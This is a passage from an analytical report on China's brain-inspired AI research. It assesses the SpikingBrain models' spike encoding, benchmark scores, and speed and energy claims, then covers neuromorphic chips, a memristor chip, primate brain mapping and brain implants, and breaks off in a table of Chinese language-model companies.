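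Conversion works because all these kinds of attention use queries, keys and values. Pan and colleagues could copy the trained weights that produce them and then train the whole model to work with the new formulas. They used about 150 billion tokens for this, less than 2 per cent of the 10 trillion or so that developers typically need to train such a model from scratch. That figure covers only the conversion and excludes the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba had already trained the original model.

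The converted models were weaker than the original, Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7B model scored 65.8 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2. The 76B model came closer, scoring 73.6 against Qwen2.5-7B's 75.3 in a separate run. It has about ten times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B but scored lower on all five tests in that comparison. The added experts seem to have recovered some of the accuracy lost in the conversion.

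Long texts were a bigger problem. In a smaller experiment, Pan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B in several ways and asked each version to find one fact planted in a text. At 4,000 tokens, the version with alternating layers scored 97 per cent, because the fact was still inside the sliding window. At 8,000 tokens, it scored 44 per cent, against 98 per cent for full attention.

Version 1.0's hardware achievement is more solid. Its developers trained both models on hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The chips reached 23.4 per cent of their theoretical maximum computing speed when training the 7B model, while Nvidia A800 chips reached 25.8 per cent of theirs with the same set-up. The team had to use older versions of some programming tools and fix memory errors and deadlocks, but the training is good evidence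 that Chinese chips can handle a job of this size.

### Turning numbers into spikes

The numbers that pass between layers, called activations, can normally take almost any value. Version 1.0 turns them into spikes in two steps. First it sets a threshold V from the average size of the activations x, then divides each activation by V and rounds the result to a whole number s:

V = mean(|x|) / k and s = round(x / V)

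A larger k lowers the threshold V, which improves accuracy but produces more spikes. Pan and colleagues chose k = 3. For activations of 0.05, −0.35, 0.6 and 1.4, the average size, ignoring signs, is 0.6, so V is 0.6/3, or 0.2.

| Activation | Divided by V | Rounded | Spikes standing for 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −0.35 | −1.75 | −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
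| 1.4 | 7 | 7 | 1, 1, 1 |

The second step writes each whole number in binary, with one digit per time step and negative spikes for negative numbers. Instead of multiplying a weight by 7, a suitable chip adds the weight three times, once each for the 4, the 2 and the 1. It can double a binary number with very little computation by shifting the digits. It does nothing for the activation of 0.05.

Version 2.0 uses almost the same method. It scales activations to 8-bit whole numbers in groups of 128, then expands each number into seven time steps of positive or negative spikes.

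These spikes are further from biology than those of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The potential doesn't leak, the threshold depends on the input, and during training a single rounding operation replaces the whole sequence. In the 2.0 paper, Pan and colleagues describe the whole numbers and the spike sequences as mathematically equivalent, so in practice a spike train in SpikingBrain is another way of writing an integer. Many engineers already convert activations to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, without trying to imitate the brain.

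Li told Zhao that ordinary models reduce the neuron to a point, and that his group wanted to give each unit rich internal dynamics, like a "small universe" (小宇宙). The two released versions of SpikingBrain instead simplified the neuron so that it would train efficiently. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it means SpikingBrain isn't yet a large-scale test of Li's original idea.

### SpikingBrain 2.0

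Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. It consists of two models with 5 billion weights each, one for text and one that also handles images. Both are much smaller than the 76B model of version 1.0. The text model has 36 layers with three kinds of attention:

1. Nine layers use sparse softmax attention. They divide the earlier text into blocks, average the keys in each block and compare the current query with those averages. They then apply the full-attention formula only to the blocks that match best. In training with 512,000 tokens, each of these layers picked 12 blocks out of 128, or 9.4 per cent of the text.
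2. Twenty-six layers use sparse linear attention. Each keeps several summaries instead of one. For every token, a small gate scores the summaries, and the layer updates and reads only those with the highest scores, plus one that it always uses. The layer has more room for details at almost the same cost. A small sliding window of 128 tokens helps with nearby words.
3. The last layer keeps full attention, because it makes training more stable.

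The first two groups are in the roughly 1:3 ratio that the developers advertise. To choose the type of attention for each layer, they replaced the full attention in one layer at a time with sparse linear attention and tested the 36 resulting models. They used sparse softmax attention in the layers where this change made scores fall sharply, most of which were near the start of the network. In a short trial, a model with layers chosen this way scored 60.3 on MMLU, compared with 55.2 for one with evenly spaced layers.

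They then converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of Alibaba's model that already follows instructions, as follows:

1. They copied most of its weights and gave the new parts random ones. The result could barely predict text.
2. They trained it on 3 billion tokens to imitate both the original's predictions and the outputs of its attention layers. This restored 96.4 per cent of the original's MMLU score.
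3. They trained it on 11 billion tokens that included long documents, in stages of 64,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Without this step, the model could not handle long texts, even though the original could.
4. They showed it 500,000 examples of questions and instructions with good answers, then another 500,000 with written-out reasoning.
5. In a final experiment, the model wrote its own answers to mathematics problems and learned to match the word probabilities of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that reasons better.

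The first four steps took 4,656 chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each ran) on Nvidia A100s. The image model took another 1,977, for a total of 6,633, or about nine days on 32 chips. The published breakdown lists no hours for the fifth step and, as before, leaves out the computing used to train Alibaba's original models. The text model used 14 billion tokens in the second and third steps, less than a tenth of what version 1.0 used.

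The training and speed results reported for version 2.0 come from runs on American chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100, so they do not add to the evidence that Chinese chips can train such models.

### How much ability survived

The most widely quoted result is that 2.0 keeps over 95 per cent of Qwen3-4B's average score. That figure is correct for Qwen3-4B-Base, the version before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions, but Pan and colleagues converted the Instruct version, which scores higher. Their appendix includes scores for both versions.

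| Test | SpikingBrain 2.0 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.99 | 73.09 | 72.45 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 65.88 | 62.11 | 80.05 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.20 | 85.22 | 87.95 |
| RULER-32k (finding details in long text) | 50.87 | 62.28 | 85.62 |
| Average of eight tests | 66.31 | 69.58 | 74.13 |

Version 2.0 keeps about 89 per cent of the average score of the model it was converted from, but only 59 per cent on RULER-32k, the test closest to its purpose. Comparing it with the base version is partly justified, because 2.0 was scored before it was trained to follow instructions. But the Instruct version is the better baseline for measuring what the conversion lost.

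Some of the gap remained after the later training. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 2.0 scored 33 after learning from worked solutions and 47 after the final experiment, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 77. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a shortage of equally difficult training problems. This is plausible because further training did help, and better data might narrow the gap more.

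These results are respectable for a conversion that took little compute. Nearly all of the model's ability came from an ordinary transformer, so the results don't show that a brain-inspired design can learn more from less data. They also don't show how the approach would perform at the frontier, since Qwen3-4B is a small model. SpikingBrain's developers have not reported training a large version from scratch.

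### A hundredfold or tenfold speed-up

Pan and colleagues measured speed mainly by the time to first token, how long a user waits before the answer begins. They ran both versions on Nvidia H100s and increased the number of chips in proportion to the prompt's length.

| | SpikingBrain 1.0 (7B) | SpikingBrain 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| 1 million tokens | 1.05 s against 27.9 s (26.5 times faster) | 23.0 s against 115.1 s (5 times) |
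| Chips at 1 million | 32 | 8 |
| 4 million tokens | 1.07 s against an extrapolated time (over 100 times) | 46.5 s against 470.5 s (10.13 times) |
| Chips at 4 million | 128 | 32 |
| RULER-32k score | 17.21 | 50.87 |

The tenfold figure is better supported, because both models ran at that length. In the test of version 1.0, Qwen2.5-7B did not run at 4 million tokens, so Pan and colleagues estimated its time from shorter prompts. Their estimate is probably about right, because full attention slows down predictably as prompts get longer. They also measured a 26.5-fold speed-up at 1 million tokens.

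Version 1.0 was so fast because it kept no exact record of older text, and it scored very badly at finding details in long documents. Version 2.0 keeps more of the text and spends more time searching it, so its smaller speed-up doesn't mean that the work got worse. Dividing one speed-up by the other would also mean little, because they have different baselines and were measured on different numbers of chips.

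Both figures apply only to extremely long prompts. At 250,000 tokens, 2.0 started its answer 1.84 times sooner than Qwen3-4B. In another test, on eight A100s with a 128,000-token prompt, 2.0 started after 3.1 seconds and Qwen3-4B after 5.0, but 2.0 then took 9.0 milliseconds per new token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B. At those rates, Qwen3-4B would finish first for answers longer than about 700 tokens. With a 512,000-token prompt, 2.0 both started sooner and generated tokens faster.

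The new design also saves memory. In the same test, Qwen3-4B ran out of memory at 4 million tokens, while 2.0 could process 10 million. At that length, 2.0 took almost 110 minutes to start answering. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the chips could handle 76 requests at once when running 2.0 and 24 when running Qwen3-4B. That capacity could matter more to a company serving many customers than a record at 4 million tokens.

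### How much is due to the spikes

The most useful experiment on this question is in a revised version of the 1.0 paper. Pan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B with the new attention alone, with spikes alone and with both, training each version on 5 billion tokens.

| Version | MMLU | Time to first token at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.78 | 12.6 s |
| New attention | 56.08 | 4.7 s |
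| Spikes | 61.17 | 12.6 s |
| New attention and spikes | 54.87 | 4.7 s |

On graphics processors, the new attention accounts for all of the speed-up and most of the loss in accuracy. Spikes add no speed because the processor handles them as ordinary integers. In the 2.0 tests, the model that ran ten times faster than Qwen3-4B used conventional 16-bit numbers and no spikes. A variant with 8-bit floating-point numbers, also without spikes, was another 1.5 times faster at 4 million tokens, but Qwen3-4B could use 8-bit numbers too.

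Other companies have reached similar speeds with models they don't describe as brain-inspired. On a single MetaX chip, SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to read a 128,000-token prompt and write 128 tokens, while Mistral-7B, a French model that relies on sliding-window attention, took 11.9 seconds. The sparse softmax attention in SpikingBrain 2.0 comes from Moonshot, which has also built a model with linear attention, Kimi Linear. Another Chinese model, MiniCPM-SALA, mixes sparse and linear attention as SpikingBrain 2.0 does.

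Pan and colleagues give biological reasons for their choices. They compare the running summary of linear attention to human memory, and the selection of blocks and summaries to how the brain's memory circuits suppress noise. These comparisons may well have guided Li's group, as his remark about forgetting suggests. But engineers had already published the basic methods, so the comparisons are weak evidence that copying the brain produces ideas that others would miss.

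### How much energy the spikes would save

The case for spikes therefore depends on saving energy, and the evidence for that is weaker. The table separates what Pan and colleagues measured on working machines from what they calculated or simulated.

| Claimed result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.0: first token 26.5 times sooner at 1 million tokens | Measured on H100s |
| 1.0: over 100 times sooner at 4 million tokens | Measured for 1.0, extrapolated for Qwen2.5-7B |
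| 1.0: a 1B version writes up to 15.39 times faster than Llama3.2-1B | Measured on an Intel desktop processor |
| 1.0: 97.7 per cent less energy for the basic arithmetic | Calculated from published energy use per operation |
| 2.0: first token 10.13 times sooner at 4 million tokens | Measured on H100s |
| 2.0: 64.31 per cent of spike positions empty | Counted while running the model |
| 2.0: 46.5 per cent less power and 70.6 per cent less chip area | Simulated circuit |

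Pan and colleagues got the 1B result on a desktop computer, using a software framework for mobile devices, but 赵 reports it as a speed-up on a mobile phone.

The energy estimate for 1.0 is based on an average of 1.13 spikes per activation. Adding an 8-bit weight takes about 0.03 picojoules, so one activation uses about 0.034 picojoules per weight. A conventional 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, and the 8-bit version takes 0.23. Conventional arithmetic therefore uses about 43 times as much energy as spikes at 16 bits, but less than 7 times as much at 8 bits. The 8-bit comparison is fairer, since anyone can switch to 8-bit numbers without using spikes.

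Even that figure covers only the arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch weights from memory, detect spikes and send them to the right place. Pan and colleagues point out that memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a processor may have to fetch the weights of silent units along with those it needs. They call their assumptions idealised and say real savings will depend on the chip's design.

The share of empty positions can also be misleading. Writing the number 1 with three binary digits leaves 67 per cent of positions empty, and writing it with seven leaves 86 per cent empty, but the chip performs one addition either way. The number of spikes per activation is a better guide. Version 2.0 averages about 2.5 spikes per activation (35.69 per cent of seven positions), roughly twice as many as version 1.0. Average accuracy over eight tests fell by only 0.69 per cent when Pan and colleagues switched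 to 8-bit whole numbers, which carry the same information as the spikes.

For 2.0 they also designed a circuit for the spiking arithmetic and a conventional 8-bit circuit for comparison. They translated both into the basic components of a 28-nanometre chip, a fairly old generation, and simulated them with real data from the model. At 500 megahertz, the spiking design used 317 milliwatts and the conventional one used 593.

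This is better evidence than the calculation for 1.0 because it includes the circuit's control logic. But nobody has reported making the chip, and the comparison lists power and area without the time each circuit needs for the same job. Energy is power multiplied by time, and the spiking circuit handles the digits one after another. If it takes more than about 1.9 times as long as the conventional circuit, it uses more energy. Publishing the energy per generated token for both designs would show which uses less.

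The publicly available software doesn't save energy this way either. *SpikingBrain 7B*, the guide to the version 1.0 code, describes the software's method as "pseudo-spiking", an approximation for research and prototypes.

### Other spiking models

Li's group and its partners have written several other papers on spiking language models. Li co-wrote *SpikeLLM*, which came out before SpikingBrain, applied spikes to models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and describes the result as the first spiking large language model. In April 2026, researchers from the Institute of Automation and the Beijing Academy of AI released *Spike-driven Large Language Model*. They wrote that running a model with billions of weights purely on sparse additions "remains an open challenge", and they proposed two ways to make its units fire less often. Much of the Chinese work in this area therefore comes from a small group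 of authors, so agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than matching results from separate groups.

Huang (2026), in *SpikingMamba*, reports a similar trade-off in a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights. Like SpikingBrain, it got its ability from an existing language model, in this case by learning from Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. The spiking version has an estimated energy advantage of 4.76 times over the original. Its accuracy was 4.78 per cent lower than the original's at first and 2.23 per cent lower after reinforcement learning.

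BrainCog is Zeng Yi's open-source spiking-network platform for modelling functions such as perception, decision-making and movement, and for simulating parts of the brain. It is closer to neuroscience than SpikingBrain is, but it isn't a language model, so tests such as MMLU don't apply to it.

### Outside scrutiny

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, 2026), the journal version of the 1.0 paper, appeared in the peer-reviewed *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The revised paper includes a section on failures. For example, training on short texts joined together did little to improve the model's handling of long ones, so version 2.0 used documents that were already long.

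Most public criticism of SpikingBrain has been about its publicity. A commenter in *SpikingBrain 1.0*, a discussion on the Thousand Brains forum, objected to news reports that called the model "brain-like" when its developers had said "brain-inspired", and noted that the hundredfold speed-up was an extrapolation. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) made the same point about the speed-up. It also advised that a shorter prompt with the right material might work better for finding one clause in a contract, which the RULER scores support.

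No independent group seems to have replicated either version in print. The developers have released both as open source, so a laboratory with enough graphics processors could check the speed and accuracy claims fairly easily. The energy claims are harder to check without a chip. Li told Zhao that the group is working towards one, but that the approach is still far from really working (离真正跑通还很远).

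## What have brain-like chips, brain maps and brain-computer interfaces contributed?

Other Chinese groups have built the kind of spiking chip that Li's group still lacks. China also leads an international programme to map primate brains and has begun putting brain implants into patients. These projects have produced working machines, research tools and some early benefits for patients, but there is little sign so far that they have improved frontier AI.

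### Neuromorphic chips and graphics processors

A graphics processor works on whole blocks of numbers at once. It keeps most of a large model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them before using them. Companies that run language models reduce this fetching by processing many users' requests together, so the processor fetches each weight once for all of them.

A neuromorphic chip spreads its memory among many small cores, each of which stores the weights and potentials of its own neurons. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip of this kind from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab. The chip has a 24-by-24 grid of nodes. One contains an ordinary processor that manages the chip, and the other 575 run neurons. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message with the neuron's address across the chip. The receiving core looks up the weights of that neuron's connections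 and adds them to the potentials of the connected neurons. A core that receives no messages stays almost idle.

Darwin3 can also learn while it runs. Its ten main instructions cover the usual steps of a spiking network, such as updating a potential or changing a weight. Researchers can therefore program different kinds of neurons and learning rules, including the spike-timing rule that Xu Bo and Mu-ming Poo favour. Ma and colleagues say Intel's Loihi chips allow a narrower range of learning rules. The European SpiNNaker machine is very flexible because it uses general-purpose processors, but they consider it slower and less efficient.

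Limited storage is a serious obstacle to running language models on brain-like chips. One Darwin3 chip has room for about 100 million synapses, or connections between neurons. If each synapse held one weight, the 7-billion-weight version of SpikingBrain would need about 70 chips, and frontier models, which are much larger, would need many more.

### Tianjic

Tsinghua University's Tianjic was an early chip that could run spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side. Pei, Deng and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2019 as a step towards general AI. They used one chip to control a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, avoided obstacles and followed spoken commands.

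The later paper *Brain-inspired global-local learning incorporated with neuromorphic computing* (2020) reports that Tianjic has 156 cores with memory close to the computing circuits. It also proposes a way for the chip to combine local learning rules, which adjust each connection, with a global signal that corrects the whole network. No neuromorphic chip could do both at the time, so the researchers tested the idea on a simulated, extended version of Tianjic. The bicycle was good evidence that one efficient chip could run several small networks, but much weaker evidence of progress towards general AI, because each network did a narrow job.

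### Darwin Monkey and Hala Point

In August 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, a brain-inspired computer also called Wukong (悟空), which has 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers. Its closest Western counterpart is Hala Point, which Intel built in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. The figures come from Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* and Intel.

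| | Darwin Monkey | Hala Point |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 960 Darwin3 | 1,152 Loihi 2 |
| Neurons | Over 2 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Synapses | Over 100 billion | 128 billion |
| Power | About 2,000 W in typical use | 2,600 W at most |

The Chinese machine has about twice as many neurons as Intel's Hala Point, but the two have similar numbers of synapses and use similar amounts of power. Neither is a commercial product. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reports that Intel has no plans to sell Hala Point. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard calls it "the start, we hope, of large-scale neuromorphic computing".

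Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's neuron count approaches that of a macaque, but it may be only about a third as high. A macaque brain has about 13 billion cells, and about half of them are neurons if the proportion is the same as in people. The difference in connections is much greater, with about 45 synapses per neuron in Darwin Monkey and around 10,000 in a human brain.

The university says the machine runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. It did not announce which DeepSeek model this was, how well it scored, how fast it ran or how much energy it used per token. DeepSeek's releases at the time ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. The largest had several times as many weights as the machine has synapses, so the university probably used one of the smaller ones. Running an existing model on new hardware is an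 engineering achievement, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

Darwin Monkey also simulates the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. The newspaper Guangming Daily described these simulations as preliminary (初步) in *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世* (2025), but the university's English announcement left out that qualification.

### What the Darwin wafer measured

*DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed measurements for a smaller system by the same group, with 64 Darwin3 chips mounted on a single silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. Messages between chips normally travel through a circuit board, which is far slower and less efficient than a connection inside a chip. The wafer replaces the board with much denser wiring. The system has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses and uses about 100 watts.

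The newer contribution from Zhu and colleagues is a way to assemble a wafer-scale neuromorphic system from separately made and tested chips, with spring-loaded pins that keep contact when the wafer bends. They call their system a pioneering demonstration of wafer-scale neuromorphic computing, though they cite one that the European BrainScaleS group published in 2010.

The wafer used an average of 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation, measured at the main power supply. That is more than 160 times the 0.03 picojoules that SpikingBrain's developers assumed for adding an 8-bit weight. Their figure covers only the addition, which can be a tiny part of a real machine's energy use.

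The wafer's peak speed is 64 trillion synaptic operations per second. At its average of 4.9 picojoules per operation, that speed would take about 314 watts, so the wafer cannot have reached both figures in the same run at 100 watts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on brain simulations and reported no results on AI tasks. They compared the connections in each simulated brain with those in the biological data. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.896 for a zebrafish brain and 0.645 for a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons spread over 32 chips. These scores measure how well the system reproduced the wiring, not whether the simulated mouse brain could produce any of a mouse's behavior.

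### A language model on Loihi 2

The best published test of a language model on a neuromorphic chip comes from researchers in Europe and the United States. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights. Each weight in a layer is zero or plus or minus one fixed value, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. Like linear attention, the model keeps a fixed-size memory of the earlier text, so long texts don't slow it down.

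They compared it with a similar-sized transformer on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. They also ran their own model on an H100, Nvidia's much larger data-centre processor. The table gives the results for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Model and chip | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: energy per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: energy per token |
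|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| New model, H100 | 13.5 | 9,800 mJ | 84,600 | 0.9 mJ |
| Transformer, Jetson | 12.8 | 1,200 mJ | 1,440 | 11.5 mJ |

Loihi 2 was about three times as fast as either Nvidia chip at generating text, and used much less energy. But the H100 processed the prompt almost 13 times faster and used a quarter of the energy, because it could handle many tokens at once. Abreu and colleagues also tested only one request at a time. That is realistic for a phone or a robot, but a data centre would combine many requests and use the H100 far more efficiently.

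The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from an unfinished version. The model was also weak, averaging 39.6 per cent on six language tests, while an Alibaba model with 500 million weights averaged 51.1. Abreu and colleagues think better training would close much of that gap. Their results are reasonable evidence for running small models on neuromorphic chips in battery-powered devices. They trained the model on conventional hardware, so the results don't show whether neuromorphic chips would help with training.

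Some Chinese companies seem to be pursuing similar uses. Leiphone's *WRC2026*, a report from the World Robot Conference in August 2026, describes robots starting to use brain-inspired computing for perception and low-level control. A robot could use an efficient spiking chip to react to a touch or a moving object, and a conventional language model to plan.

### The Peking University chip

In July 2026, newspapers reported that a Chinese chip was up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100. The figure is for reconstructing the surface of the brain from MRI scans. Some coverage was misleading about what the chip does. The headline *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) calls it "brain-mimicking", but the chip models the shape of a brain and does not use spikes.

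Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, built the chip at Peking University with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It runs a "neural dynamical system", which combines a neural network with an equation for continuous change. To reconstruct a brain surface, a small network calculates which way each point on a mesh should move. The computer moves the points a short distance, calculates again and repeats until the mesh follows the folds in the scan. In its simplest form, each step is

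x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · f(x(t))

where x is the position, f is the direction and speed that the network calculates, and Δt is the size of the step. Large steps save time but cause errors. Suppose x starts at 1 and f(x) = −x. The exact position at time 0.5 is about 0.607. One step of 0.5 gives 0.5, and two steps of 0.25 give 0.5625, which is closer but takes twice the work. The chip uses a more accurate formula that runs the network four times per step, but it still has to choose Δt. A conventional processor tries a step size, estimates the error and tries again if the error is too large.

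The Peking University team did much of this search in the memory itself. A phase-change memory cell stores a number as its electrical conductance, which depends on how much of its material is crystalline. The conductance drifts after programming, which engineers usually treat as a defect. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) explains how the team measured the drift and used it to represent a changing step size. If the error is too large, the chip reprograms the cell and searches for a smaller step. Other cells store the network's weights. A voltage across a cell produces a current proportional to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so the cells multiply and add without moving the weights.

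One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds at an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) presents this as brain-like speed, which can only refer to the time scale, since neural activity changes over tens of milliseconds. A whole reconstruction needs many iterations. According to Maier, it took 426 milliseconds at the same tolerance and 3.8 milliseconds at a much looser one, compared with 1.8 to 21 seconds on the A100. These times suggest that the 478-fold figure applies to the loosest tolerance and the 50-fold figure to the strictest.

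Cai and colleagues calculated both figures from hardware measurements and simulations. The A100 also dates from 2020, so a newer graphics processor would probably reduce the gap. The chip was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than other hardware designed for this kind of calculation and used 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. This comparison gives a better idea of what the invention added than the one with the A100.

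The speed-up doesn't carry over to training language models, for three reasons. Much of the gain comes from replacing the search for a step size, which a transformer doesn't have. The networks are also tiny, with weight grids of at most 128 by 128, or 16,384 weights, while the small SpikingBrain 2.0 has 5 billion. A calculation this small leaves most of a graphics processor idle, which makes the A100 look slower than it would on a language model. Finally, the chip runs a network that is already trained. Training a language model requires many very small changes to its weights, but these memory cells have only 16 levels and need electrical pulses to change them.

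The chip could still be useful in medicine. Surgeons might get an updated map of a patient's brain during an operation, and researchers could more quickly study the changes that come with Alzheimer's disease. Yang Yuchao, who led the work, also hopes it will help brain-computer interfaces. None of these uses has yet been demonstrated in a hospital.

### Mapping primate brains

In September 2025, scientists meeting in Shanghai launched the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, with Poo as its chair. It will run for 25 years and study marmosets, macaques and people. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) lists nine member institutions from Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain, along with more than 100 individual scientists from 25 countries. Shanghai and the central government had promised money but were still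 negotiating the amounts at the launch.

The consortium wants atlases that record every type of cell, which genes each cell uses and where its fibres go. Scientists have already mapped fruit fly and zebrafish brains at the level of single cells and circuits. A marmoset brain has more than a billion cells, and a macaque brain has about 13 billion. BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, has a new device that its developers say can read gene activity in nearly a million cells at a time. At that rate, one macaque brain would take about 13,000 runs.

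China's advantages in this work include large brain-imaging facilities in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen, and fewer legal barriers to invasive experiments on monkeys. Poo promises to meet the ethical standards of every member country. Political tensions had kept American institutions from joining by the launch, though some American scientists took part individually. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, told Science that the two countries' efforts were "highly complementary", since the Americans have concentrated on molecular studies and only begun to trace anatomy.

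Marcello Rosa, a member of the consortium, admitted that some of its aims might look unattainable even in 25 years, but thought the scientists were working through the technical problems systematically. For comparison, Zeng expects a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain to take another five to ten years. *Science* lists two benefits, better treatments for conditions such as stroke and Alzheimer's disease and clues to what makes human thought distinctive, but none for AI.

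### From a map to an algorithm

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but two networks with the same wiring can behave differently. For example, given the same steady input, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron may fire regularly or never, depending on how fast it leaks, which the map doesn't show.

To turn a map into a working program, scientists would also need to know how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how each neuron responds over time. The consortium's atlases should help more than a wiring diagram alone, because they include data on cell types and genes, and neurons of the same type tend to behave alike. AI developers would most like to know how the brain changes its connections when it learns, but a map of preserved tissue shows only the result of those changes.

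Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the roundworm's neurons since 1986, but they still can't predict all of its behaviour from the wiring. A primate map could still reveal a pattern of connections that engineers can copy, as the early designers of neural networks borrowed the idea of the neuron. Those designers didn't need a complete map, though, and nobody can predict which details of a map will matter. So far AI has probably helped brain mapping more than the other way round, since researchers rely on AI to trace fibres through millions of images.

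### Human trials of brain implants

China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) reports that China plans to start using its Beinao-1 implant in selected top hospitals nationwide by 2027, the first target year in the 2025 national guideline. Clinical guidelines and technical standards should follow by 2030.

Beinao-1 is a flexible sheet of electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain and sends its signals wirelessly. Neuralink, Elon Musk's American company, puts electrodes into the brain tissue. Electrodes on the surface do less damage, but each one picks up the combined activity of many neurons. A second Chinese device, Beinao-2, has fine electrodes that enter the tissue and can detect single neurons firing. In June 2026, its developers were testing it on large animals and planned to start testing it in people by the end of the year.

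Zhang Lei, who runs the company behind both devices, told China Daily that a patient paralysed by a spinal injury received Beinao-1 in February 2025. The patient has since controlled a computer cursor, a robotic arm and a muscle-stimulation system, and has gradually recovered some use of the arms. Control of the cursor and robotic arm is direct evidence that the implant can pick up usable signals. The recovery may have come from the implant, the muscle stimulation or months of practice, and one patient without a comparison group isn't enough to tell which.

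Zhang expected to finish recruiting patients in 2026 for the trials that regulators need before they can approve Beinao-1. The company would then apply for a medical device certificate in 2027. The hospital programme is supposed to begin by that year, so there is little time for delays. Unlike individual success stories, the trials should show how often the implant works, how long its signals last and how many patients have complications.

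### Merging people and machines

Some Chinese researchers and officials want to use brain-computer interfaces for more than medicine. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research"* reports that Chinese ministry documents describe a plan to "merge" human and machine intelligence, both metaphorically and literally. CSET also found that leading Chinese scientists in the field broadly agree on the long-term goal of transforming cognition, and that many researchers and funders see improving healthy people's abilities as a main purpose of the work.

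That is good evidence of what they want, but the medical results provide little evidence that they are close to achieving it. To move a cursor, an implant only needs to distinguish a few intended movements, and even a slow one may help a paralysed patient a great deal. A healthy person can already type and speak, so an implant would have to work much better than a keyboard or voice to justify brain surgery. Literal "merging" would mean passing ideas or memories between a brain and a computer. CSET mentions higher productivity and hands-free control of equipment as possible strategic advantages. Hands-free control is more realistic and doesn't require merging.

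The published result closest to an interface that improves AI is a two-way system on a memristor chip, which Chinese researchers described in *Nature Electronics*. In most interfaces, engineers train a decoder to translate brain signals into commands, but the decoder gradually becomes less accurate as the signals change. In the new system, the decoder and the user adapt to each other. Ling writes in *Chinese scientists make brain-computer co-evolution possible for the first time* that the researchers reported a hundredfold gain in efficiency and hoped to use the system in portable devices.

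The interface did improve a small AI system, the decoder, but only at reading one person's brain signals, which would not help a language model reason or a robot plan. None of the trials and studies above shows an interface making a general-purpose AI model more capable. To test for that, researchers could train the same model with and without brain recordings, using equal amounts of other data and computing, and compare the two versions on a held-out test.

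## How do China's leading language-model companies work?

China's strongest general-purpose AI comes from companies that build language models by much the same methods as their American rivals. The designs that DeepSeek and Moonshot published in 2026 use no spiking neurons, brain maps or neuromorphic chips. Both companies are short of computing power, and much of their published engineering is meant to get more out of the chips they have.

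### The companies and their backers

| Company | Origin and money | Latest main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund; Tencent and CATL | V4-Pro (August 2026), V4.1-Flash-1017 (October) | Published |
| Moonshot | Start-up backed by Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Published in November |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tsinghua University; now a listed company | GLM-5.3 (by September) | Published for earlier models such as GLM-5.1 |
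| Alibaba | Its own retail and cloud businesses | Qwen4-Max (November) | Not published, unlike many earlier Qwen models |

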